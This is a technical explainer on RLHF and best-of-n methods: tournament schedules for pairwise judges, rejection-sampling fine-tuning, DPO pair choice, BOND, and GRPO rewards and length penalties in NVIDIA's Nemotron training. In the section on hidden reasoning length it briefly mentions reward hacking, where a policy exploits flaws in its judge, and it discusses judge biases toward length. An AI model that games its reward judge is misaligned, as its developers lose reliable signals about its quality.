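The most thorough schedule compares every pair and picks the answer with the most wins. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) includes a short proof of when this works. Suppose some of the answers are acceptable and the rest are not, and the judge is right whenever it compares one of each kind. If there are B unacceptable answers, each acceptable answer has at least B wins, while each unacceptable one has at most B − 1 because it can beat only others of its own kind. The answer with the most wins must therefore be acceptable, even if the judge cannot rank two good answers or two bad ones.

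A knockout tournament compares answers in pairs, and only the winners advance to the next round. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses this for best-of-n selection and reserves the all-pairs schedule, with Elo ratings, for cases where every answer needs a rating. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a running champion. It shuffles the answers, compares the first two, and then compares the current winner with each remaining answer in turn. This takes as many comparisons as a knockout, but they must happen one after another. A knockout among 16 answers needs only four rounds, and the comparisons within a round can run at the same time.

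The last schedule compares each candidate with the same fixed answer, perhaps one from an older model. All the comparisons can run at once, but the candidates are never compared with each other. If 12 of 16 candidates beat the fixed answer, a win-or-loss verdict cannot rank those 12. NVIDIA's six-point ranking helps a little because it has three grades of victory, but if the fixed answer is much weaker than the candidates, most of them would still tie for the top grade.

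Mistakes by the judge affect the schedules differently. Suppose the judge picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, independently in each comparison. The best of 16 answers has to win four knockout matches, so it is selected with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%. With a running champion, it has to win once if it comes last in the queue and 15 times if it comes first, and its chance averaged over all places is 46%. With 64 answers, the chances fall to 53% for the knockout and 14% for the running champion.

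Losing the best answer matters less than these numbers suggest, because judges make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality, so the replacement is usually nearly as good. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) acknowledges that a knockout can eliminate a strong answer early, but reports that this was rarely a problem. Judging each match several times and taking the majority verdict, as *Reward Reasoning Model* does, also reduces errors. With three independent verdicts per match, the 90%-accurate judge becomes 97% accurate, and the best of 16 answers survives the knockout 89% of the time. This takes 45 judgements, fewer than the 120 needed to compare every pair once.

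*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of learning from noisy comparisons, covers a knockout algorithm that repeats matches until its result is reliable. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of candidates, but it quadruples when the acceptable gap in quality between the winner and the best candidate is halved. Repeating matches doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time. If the judge favours long answers, a majority vote of its decisions will favour them too. Swapping the order of the two answers deals with one such error, the judge's bias towards an answer's position, and *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) includes a correction for order in its tournaments.

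A judge that only compares drafts may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three then cannot be ranked, $F$ is undefined, and the winner of a knockout depends on which drafts are paired first. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists when people's preferences are known only from comparisons. The win rate avoids this problem. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines it as the probability that a judge prefers the selected answer to one from a reference policy, without assuming that either has a score.

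These schedules are designed to find a winner, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer. To get those scores, NVIDIA compares each answer with the next one, and the last answer with the first.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to put selection into the weights is SFT on the winning answers. Developers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If $\pi^{(n)}$ is the best-of-n policy, training minimises

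$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi^{(n)}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

which makes each winner as probable as possible. The losing answers drop out of the data altogether.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) turned this into a loop. For each of 2,048 prompts, the policy wrote up to 32 answers and a reward model picked the best. The researchers then trained the policy on the winners with two passes of SFT, and the improved policy wrote the next set of answers. The initial policy was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already fine-tuned on conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply.

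The starting model's average reward on new prompts was 0.77. RAFT with 32 answers per prompt raised it to 2.29, and the main PPO baseline reached 2.08. Seven people compared the RAFT and PPO models' answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written which. They preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model trained with half the KL penalty, RAFT's lead narrowed to 44 to 32, with 24 ties.

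The comparison between RAFT and PPO was uneven because PPO needs four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which estimates expected reward. To make them fit, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights with PPO. RAFT loads one model at a time, so they could use it to update the whole policy. The result is good evidence that RAFT is practical on modest hardware, but weaker evidence that SFT on winners is better than PPO when memory is plentiful.

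Sampling more answers per prompt raised the final reward, with diminishing returns, as the formulas predict. In one set of runs, the final rewards were 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 with 8, 16 and 32 answers per prompt. Dong and colleagues give the diminishing returns as a reason to run many rounds of selection with a modest number of answers in each. Their runs leveled off after about 10 to 18 rounds.

Even after training, the policy had gained only part of the benefit of selection. Its single answers averaged a reward of 2.29, while best-of-32 answers from the starting model averaged 3.43. A developer who could generate 32 samples per reply would have scored higher by selecting from the starting model's answers.

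Later experiments were less favourable to SFT on winners. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a small model that writes movie reviews, with a classifier rewarding positive ones. SFT on winners could not combine a high reward with a low KL divergence, and the methods described below did better. One likely reason is that the loss contains no information about the responses the winner beat. If all 16 emails to the flatmate open with an apology, the winner does too, and SFT reinforces the apology along with whatever made that draft the best.

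### Training on the best and the worst answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a losing answer as well. It trains the policy on pairs, without a separate reinforcement learning step, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

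This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio, which measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The loss falls when the chosen answer $y_w$ gains probability relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. If the same apology appears in both emails, its effect on the loss largely cancels out.

In iterative DPO, the current policy generates n answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, DPO trains the policy on that pair, and the updated policy generates the next set. With a pairwise judge, a knockout tournament finds the best of 16 answers in 15 comparisons. The worst answer must have lost its first match, so a second tournament among the eight first-round losers finds it in seven more comparisons, for a total of 22.

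*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains why the chosen answers should be very good. DPO adjusts the probabilities of answers only through the pairs in its training data, so the loss doesn't directly raise the probability of excellent answers that are missing from those pairs. A larger n makes excellent answers more likely to appear among the samples, which suggests that developers should sample as many answers as their compute allows.

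Sampling more answers per prompt can make the trained model worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on pairs of the best and worst answers from 5 to 200 samples per prompt. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers. Scores did not improve steadily beyond five samples, and they clearly declined for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

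To find out why, the researchers picked seven of 200 answers per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 pairings, producing 84 models. The most reliable choice paired an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairs that were too similar did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% when the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean.

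The problem therefore came from the rejected answer. The worst of 200 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and an answer that bad may be garbled or off topic. A policy learns little about writing a tactful email from a comparison with a garbled one. The best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of those the researchers tracked but not the best results, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting.

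Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to choose the best of all n answers but reject the worst of only five. Raising n then improves the chosen answer without making the rejected one absurd. Results did improve with n, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, though for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 below. The exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme. All these experiments used a single pass of DPO, so they show how to choose pairs within one round but not how that choice affects results over several rounds.

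### Matching the best-of-n distribution directly

DPO sets no target for the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and it can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one loses more. The best-of-n formula supplies a target. If a policy matched best-of-n exactly, the log-ratio of the best of n answers would exceed that of the worst by

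$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

on average, which is 5.5 nats for n = 4. BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains the policy towards this gap and adds an SFT term on the best answer to keep its probability up.

Two other methods train the policy $\pi$ to match the whole best-of-n distribution $\pi^{(n)}$ by minimising a KL divergence, and the order of the two distributions affects the training. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi)$ is the same as SFT on winners. It heavily penalises the policy for missing any answer that best-of-n might give, so the policy spreads its probability widely, including over some mediocre answers. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)})$ penalises the policy for writing answers that best-of-n would rarely give. It is a form of reinforcement learning with the log-percentile as the reward, and it can make the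 policy favour too narrow a range of answers.

BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BOND}}(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}\big)$$

In a summarisation experiment with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues compared weighting the two directions equally ($\lambda = 0.5$) with using each alone. Equal weighting reduced both divergences and raised the log-percentile of the summaries about as much as the second direction alone. The first direction, SFT on winners, raised it less. This agrees with the poor result Amini and colleagues got with SFT.

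Estimating a percentile takes extra samples, and the researchers used 16 per prompt. Their practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers, one from the current policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the policy's recent weights. SFT trains the policy on the better of the two anchor answers. The policy's own answer gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it is worse than both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. This value was chosen to give a median answer the right expected reward. A median answer is worse than both anchor answers with probability 1/4, so its expected reward is −log 16 ÷ 4 = −log 2, the logarithm of its percentile, 0.5. Because the anchor improves along with the policy, the gains from picking the better of two answers compound during training.

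This reward requires only comparisons between answers, so a pairwise judge could supply it, although Sessa and colleagues used a reward model that scores single answers. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, did with any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND among its reinforcement learning methods.

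Amini and colleagues' method, variational best-of-n, uses only the second direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)})$, and optimises it with PPO. In the movie-review test, they trained each method at many strengths and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Half of these came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from BoNBoN and PPO with the standard objective.

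The second test is more informative about quality because the summaries were scored by a larger reward model not used in training. With n = 100, variational best-of-n beat standard PPO when the models sampled conservatively and matched it when they sampled more freely. Actual best-of-n selection beat every trained model, as it had in the movie-review test. So far, trained models have achieved part of the gain from selection with a fraction of the inference compute.

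Most of the other evidence for these methods consists of scores from the reward model used in training. These scores show that the methods raise the proxy reward efficiently, but few of the experiments measured whether people like the answers better.

### How NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat examples

For Ultra's chat SFT data, GLM-5 wrote the answers and a GenRM chose among them. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the opening prompts came from LMArena and WildChat, which are public collections of real conversations.

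GLM-5 also simulated the user. NVIDIA guided it with hand-written strategies, such as reframing the task or applying the answer to a new situation. If the first request was for an email to a flatmate about overdue rent, the simulated user might object that the flatmate has just lost a job, or ask for the same message as a text to a landlord.

In some conversations, NVIDIA deliberately left a lower-ranked answer in an earlier turn. For example, the first draft of an email might omit the amount owed, and the user's next message would follow from that draft. The draft was part of the model's context, but SFT computed the loss only on the final answer, so it did not train the model to write the draft.

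NVIDIA also used best-of-n selection for tasks where a program can judge the candidates. To produce examples of code for its graphics chips, it generated several candidates, rejected any that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and kept the fastest of the rest. Because running time can be measured directly, this choice is less open to dispute than the selection of chat examples, which favors whatever qualities the GenRM scores highly.

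Selecting from GLM-5's answers also differs from selecting from the policy's own. When a policy learns from its own winners, every target is an answer it could already write, and exact best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. The formulas for the chat examples describe how far the winners differ from GLM-5's ordinary answers, but they don't limit how far the winners differ from Nemotron's. An answer typical of GLM-5 may be one that Nemotron would almost never produce, but SFT still trains Nemotron to imitate it, including its style and mistakes.

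Training on another model's winners can help when that model is stronger. When Dong and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on its own winners, its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21. Training it instead on winners from the larger LLaMA model raised the average to 0.74. The larger model's answers taught GPT-Neo skills that it could not have found by sampling from itself.

However, a stored set of another model's answers does not improve as the policy does. It also contains none of the policy's own mistakes, since GLM-5 wrote even the deliberately weak turns in the chat data. The chat teacher's later rounds use the policy's own answers.

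## Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores

When a policy learns from its own answers by reinforcement learning, every answer needs a reward, not only the best one. NVIDIA describes its method most fully in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Ultra's chat teacher used the same basic method, which compares the policy's answers to a prompt with one another.

### Sixteen comparisons in a circle

Each step of Nano's RLHF uses 128 prompts, and the policy generates 16 answers to each, or 2,048 in total. NVIDIA used the same prompts to train the reward model, so it had already learned from verdicts on other answers to them.

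Sixteen answers to a prompt form 120 pairs. Comparing every pair would take 15,360 judgements per step, each written out by a model with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA instead arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with the next, with the sixteenth compared to the first. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step.

Each answer appears in two matches, first in one and second in the other. If the judge adds half a point to whichever answer comes first, every answer gains that half point once, so the differences between their scores stay the same.

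An answer's base reward is the average of its helpfulness scores (from 1 to 5) in its two matches. The judge's ranking score $s_r$ (from 1 to 6) counts only when answers $i$ and $j$ tie on helpfulness. NVIDIA then adjusts both scores:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

The midpoint of the ranking scale is 3.5. If two drafts of an email both score 4 and the judge ranks the first slightly better ($s_r = 3$), their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. With a ranking of 2, the scores would become 5.5 and 2.5. That three-point gap is wider than the two-point gap in a match scored 5–3, where the ranking has no effect. Ties with a ranking of 2 should be rare, because a judge that ranks one draft clearly better will usually give it a higher helpfulness score as well.

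### From scores to advantages

Suppose the policy writes four emails to the flatmate, A, B, C and D. The judge scores A against B 4–3, B against C 3–5, C against D 4–2, and D against A 3–4. Email C scored 5 and 4 in its two matches, so its base reward is 4.5.

GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the average of its group. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* gives the formula:

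$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of PPO's critic, so it does not need to train that extra model. The four emails have a mean reward of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.79.

| Email | Scores in its two matches | Base reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 4 | 4 | +0.63 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 3 | −0.63 |
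| C | 5 and 4 | 4.5 | +1.26 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 2.5 | −1.26 |

The judge never compared the two best emails, A and C, with each other. Each won both its matches, so counting wins would tie them. C ranks higher because the judge gave it 5 against B and gave A only 4 against B. In a circle of 16, most pairs of answers have no opponent in common, so the method relies on the judge using its five-point scale consistently across matches.

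Training then changes the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})\right],$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in that answer, including the private reasoning before it. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the policy's weights that makes a token more likely. A positive advantage pushes the weights that way, and a negative one pushes them the opposite way.

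Every token in email C gets the same advantage of +1.26. If C won because of one tactful sentence, the update reinforces its clumsy greeting just as strongly. Training distinguishes the two only over many prompts, because tactful sentences appear more often in winning emails than in losing ones, while clumsy greetings appear in both.

For Nano, NVIDIA made one update per batch and then generated new answers with the updated policy, so the policy always learned from its own current behaviour. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a faster, asynchronous version, in which one set of chips generates answers while another trains the policy. New weights go to the generating chips as soon as they are ready, so an answer may begin under one version of the policy and end under the next. NVIDIA kept the weights used for generation at most one step behind those being trained, because a longer lag can reduce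 accuracy.

### When the answers are too alike

Dividing by the standard deviation puts every prompt on the same scale, but it can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose three emails have a base reward of 4 and the fourth has 4.5. The fourth email is only 0.375 points above the group's average, while C in the example above was a full point above its own, yet the fourth email's advantage of +1.73 is higher than C's. A single score from the judge that was too high could have produced that 0.375-point lead.

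*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) calls this problem discriminative collapse. The agents in the study planned trips and wrote research reports, and a judge scored their answers one at a time. As training improved the policy, its answers became more alike and their scores bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale. When the judge scored the same answers repeatedly, its scores varied about as much between runs as between answers. GRPO then amplified this noise into a strong training signal.

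To address this, they rank answers by direct comparison, arguing that a judge can often tell which of two good answers is better even when it would give both the same score. NVIDIA's judge also reads the answers in pairs, but the reward comes from the score it gives each one, and the ranking only breaks ties.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a generative judge to score answers individually. It describes pairwise judging as a bottleneck in RLHF, because the number of comparisons often grows with the square of the number of answers. The judge's training still uses preferences between answers, in an extension of the Bradley–Terry approach. The two groups disagree about whether single scores can be precise enough to distinguish answers of nearly equal quality. This precision matters more as training goes on, because the policy's answers become more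 alike.

### When the hidden reasoning grows

When NVIDIA trained Nano on the base reward alone, its responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the private reasoning, which the judge does not receive, so longer reasoning could raise the reward only by leading to a better final answer. NVIDIA therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the judge, and compares it to DeepSeek's finding that a model learns to use more computation to get higher rewards.

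Extra reasoning is often worthwhile in mathematics, but few people want to wait through thousands of hidden tokens for a short email. The base reward does not penalise those tokens, so training favours longer reasoning even when it improves the answer only slightly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes the same pattern more generally, with models learning to write at length when doing so slightly raises their chance of success.

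NVIDIA's solution compares each response's length with the others in its group. For reasoning of length $\ell_i$, it first computes a weight that is 1 for the shortest and 0 for the longest, and then subtracts the group's average weight:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j$$

It does the same for the length of the final answer and adds both terms to the base reward, each with a coefficient of 0.5:

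$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{answer}}$$

The next table applies the reasoning term to the four emails, leaving aside the length of the emails themselves.

| Email | Reasoning tokens | Base reward | Adjustment | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 4 | +0.25 | 4.25 | +0.97 |
| B | 800 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.65 |
| C | 1,200 | 4.5 | −0.25 | 4.25 | +0.97 |
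| D | 800 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −1.30 |

Email A now ties with C, which was half a point better but took three times as much reasoning. D's reasoning was shorter than C's, but D is still last.

NVIDIA also gives a conciseness bonus. The response with the shortest reasoning gains 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the response with the shortest final answer gains 0.5 under the same condition. The condition prevents the policy from earning the bonus just by writing short answers. Email A has the shortest reasoning, but its base reward of 4 is below the group's 80th percentile, so it gets no bonus.

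The length adjustment itself has no such condition. A response that is shortest in both parts gains a full point over one that is longest in both, enough to offset being one point less helpful. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes rescaling the reward according to relative length instead of subtracting a fixed penalty.

Comparing lengths within a group allows long responses to hard requests, because a long response isn't penalized if the other responses to the same prompt are just as long. But the formula always rescales the group's lengths to run from 0 to 1. If all 16 responses use between 400 and 410 reasoning tokens, the shortest still gains half a point over the longest for using ten fewer tokens.

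With these measures, verbosity fell by 30% during training, and NVIDIA reports no loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adopted both the adjustment and the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues give their judge the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, so that the judge can penalise faulty steps. This would let a judge detect padding directly, but its biases would also affect how it scores the reasoning.

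### Comparing all the pairs

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* starts from the same pretrained model as Nano and uses the same kind of judge, but compares all 120 pairs of answers for each prompt. NVIDIA made this change to improve the training signal. Each answer is now compared with every other answer, and its reward averages 15 scores instead of two, so one overly high score affects the reward less. If the judge's random error on one score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, averaging two independent scores reduces it to 0.42, and averaging 15 reduces it to 0.15.

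This requires 7.5 times as many judgements. The RLHF stage ran for about 30 steps with 128 prompts each, which required roughly 460,000 comparisons if the judge evaluated each pair once.

NVIDIA also trained this model only in thinking mode, in which it reasons privately before answering. The company had trained the previous Cascade model both with and without reasoning. Mixing the two modes made training converge faster and slightly improved some benchmark scores, but it badly damaged the model's ability to follow precise instructions and undid some of the gains from its earlier instruction training.

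In a separate RLHF run, the model's score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard v2, a chat benchmark scored by a language model, rose from 71.5 to 81.7 in 100 steps. Its creative writing score rose from 40.6 to 68.6. After 60 more steps, the creative writing score rose to 71.2, but the hard prompt score fell to 80.7. The gains are large, but they measure approval by another model, not by people. It is also unclear from these scores how much comparing all the pairs contributed.

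Other methods try to get most of the accuracy of all pairs with fewer comparisons:

- *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with up to three earlier ones: the current best, the median and the worst. A group of 16 then needs 42 comparisons. The method fits a strength to each answer from the results and scales the strengths to rewards between 0 and 1.
- *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) runs several knockout tournaments on the same answers, shuffling them each time, and adds up the points. A single knockout would give every first-round loser the same score, while repeated draws let the better losers pull ahead.
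- *ArenaRL* first compares every answer with one that the policy writes by always choosing the likeliest token. It uses the results to seed a knockout, so that the strongest answers do not eliminate one another early. For 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons for the seeding and 15 for the knockout, each judged in both orders. Zhang and colleagues found the resulting advantages almost as accurate as those from comparing all pairs.

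Speed also matters in asynchronous training because the policy may change before all the comparisons are finished. An answer cannot be compared with others until it is complete, so slow answers delay the results. *Reasoning Arena* therefore starts comparing answers as they arrive.

### Comparing every answer with the same opponent

For the alignment teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer to the same prompt from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model from Google, instead of with a neighbour in the circle. This still takes one comparison per answer, but the judge no longer has to wait for the neighbouring answer to be generated. NVIDIA does not explain the change, though it did try to speed up this stage in other ways, such as training a new version of Ultra's judge with a penalty on long reasoning so that each judgement takes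 fewer tokens.

Using the Gemma answer as a fixed opponent gives all the answers a common standard. In the circle, an email might look better beside a rude draft than beside a gracious one, so its reward may depend on its position. The policy's average score against the fixed opponent can also serve as a rough measure of progress, because the opponent does not improve during training. This average does not directly affect the updates, since GRPO subtracts it from every reward.

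*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a similar method among its baselines. A judge reads the policy's answer alongside a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, and scores the policy's answer from 1 to 10. In both methods, the other answer affects which qualities influence the judgment. For example, a draft that states the amount owed will stand out if the Gemma email is friendly but vague, but tone may matter more if the Gemma email already states the amount.

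The main drawback, as in best-of-n selection, is that the scores lose detail about how the answers compare with one another, which Zhang and colleagues also note. This problem gets worse as the policy becomes stronger than its opponent. Suppose 14 of the 16 answers beat the Gemma answer so clearly that they all score 5, while the other two score 4. The 14 each get an advantage of +0.38, and the two each get −2.65. The policy learns to avoid whatever went wrong in those two, but it learns nothing about which of the other 14 is best. If the opponent is far too strong, most answers score at the bottom of the scale instead.

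The circle avoids this mismatch because the opponents are the policy's own answers, which improve as the policy does. The anchor in *ArenaRL* also comes from the current policy. Developers who use a fixed opponent can replace its answers when they become too easy to beat.

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA also changed the reward from the judge's overall score to the average of its scores on separate criteria, or rubrics. This may recover some of the lost detail. With four criteria, the average can move in steps of a quarter of a point, so fewer answers tie.

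Averaging also gives each criterion the same weight in every situation, so an email that scores 5 for directness and 2 for kindness always averages 3.5. A judge giving an overall score might decide that kindness matters more when the flatmate has just lost a job. A plain average is easier to predict and check, but good marks on minor criteria can hide a serious fault.

The released Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.67 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, compared with 34.27 for Ultra, a model more than four times its size. NVIDIA had also updated the chat examples for SFT, collected new preference data and retrained the judge, so the fixed opponent accounts for an unknown share of the improvement.

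### How this differs from imitating the winner

With the same four emails, SFT on the best-of-n winner would train the policy only on C. GRPO also reinforces A, which was nearly as good, and makes B and D less likely. The four advantages add up to zero, so the updates that raise and lower the probability of a phrase shared by all four emails largely cancel out, as in DPO.

The two methods need almost the same amount of judging. A knockout among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons to find one winner, while the circle takes 16 and gives every answer a reward. Developers can select knockout winners once, store them, and train on them several times with ordinary SFT. GRPO instead needs new answers from the current policy after every update or two, so the policy and a large judge must both keep running throughout training.

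Imitation also limits how far the policy can move in one pass, because exact best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update starts where the last one ended, so a style that keeps scoring well can keep gaining probability as long as training continues.

Developers therefore have to set the limit themselves, through the KL penalty, the size of the updates and the number of steps. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a KL coefficient of 0.03 during RLHF to protect the model's other skills, but sets it to zero when training on instructions or long documents. Developers can also save the policy at intervals and go back to an earlier version if a later one is worse.

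## What happens between rounds, and how the teacher's skill reaches the released model

A round of RLHF ends when developers stop the updates and choose a version of the policy to keep. Before the next round, they can change any of five things:

- the prompts, for example by adding long conversations if the policy tends to lose track of them
- the human labels, by asking people to compare answers from the current policy, which may contain mistakes that older answers did not
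- the reward model, by retraining it on new labels or replacing it with a larger one
- the principles, if the reward model accepts them
- the starting policy, which can be the latest version, an earlier one or the SFT model

Collecting new labels takes the most time because people have to make them, while adding a new principle takes the least because a developer only has to edit a sentence.

### Earlier recipes and their fresh labels

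Early recipes relied on new labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward model and policy about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the best current policy and chose between its answers. Anthropic added these choices to the older ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture and trained a new policy against it, which the crowdworkers then talked to. A reward model trained only on an early policy's answers has few excellent ones to learn from, so it is least reliable on a better policy's answers.

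Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 and kept retraining the reward models so that their training data included answers from recent versions of the policy. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained the early versions using only SFT on best-of-n winners and added PPO later. At first, it trained each version only on winners from the previous one. The third version was worse than earlier ones at some things, such as writing rhyming verse, so Meta brought back the best answers from all earlier rounds.

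For Llama 3, Meta also had annotators write harder prompts as the model improved, aimed at the areas where it lagged (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO because those answers came from policies close to the one in training.

### The chat teacher's cycle

The chat teacher's cycle in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* depends less on new labels. NVIDIA used internal chat benchmarks to choose the data for the next round, and the company could change the principles while keeping the same GenRM.

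Suppose the benchmarks show that the policy apologises three times before it gives bad news. In Anthropic's 2022 setup, people would have had to compare apologetic emails with plainer ones until a new reward model learned the difference. NVIDIA can instead collect prompts that call for bad news and add the principle "apologise at most once". The next round will favour plainer drafts if the GenRM applies the principle correctly. This works only for weaknesses that the benchmarks reveal.

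The benchmarks may also be scored by a model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes one of NVIDIA's internal chat benchmarks, which has 3,713 prompts, each paired with an opponent's answer from a contest in which people voted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the new model's answer with the opponent's in both orders, and the scoring corrects for length. If NVIDIA used a similar test between Ultra's rounds, it relied on one model for the reward and another to decide what to fix. A judge from a different company is less likely to share the GenRM's errors, but both may favour the same things, such as confident prose.

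NVIDIA's account of the chat teacher mentions "multiple RLHF iterations" but does not give their number or the gain from each, so outsiders cannot tell whether the later rounds helped as much as the first. NVIDIA also does not say which weaknesses it found, which principles it changed, or whether each round started from the previous round's policy.

NVIDIA has published a training guide, also titled *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, with settings for a single RLHF run. The run starts from the student produced by the shared RLVR stage, and its only reward comes from the GenRM's comparisons. Each step uses 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, as for Nano. Outsiders can run a round of this kind because the prompts and the GenRM are public, but they cannot reproduce NVIDIA's own rounds without the teachers and the intermediate versions of the student, which are not public.

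A later version of the guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, keeps these settings but raises the default number of four-chip machines from 64 to 80. All 16 extra machines go to the pool that hosts the judge, which grows from four machines to 20.

### A larger loop around the rounds

NVIDIA distilled specialist teachers into the student twice while developing Ultra, so the chat teacher's rounds of RLHF sit inside a larger loop.

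In the first iteration, the student was the model from the shared RLVR run. NVIDIA trained specialist teachers, including the chat teacher, and distilled them into this student. It then trained new teachers, including a second chat teacher, starting from the improved student. NVIDIA distilled the new teachers and some of the original ones to produce the final model. For areas without a specialist, a copy of the RLVR student served as the teacher.

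The second chat teacher therefore started from a model that had already learned from the coding, search and safety teachers, as well as from the first chat teacher. It inherited any of the first chat teacher's bad habits that survived distillation.

### How distillation scores each token

Let $\pi^{T_i}$ be the teacher for area $i$, $\mathcal{D}_i$ the prompts for that area and $\lambda_i$ its weight. The student $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $s_t$ stands for the prompt plus everything the student has written before token $t$. Training maximises

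$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_i,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi^{T_i}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}\right].$$

This is the negative of the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, often called the reverse KL. It penalises the student for generating tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

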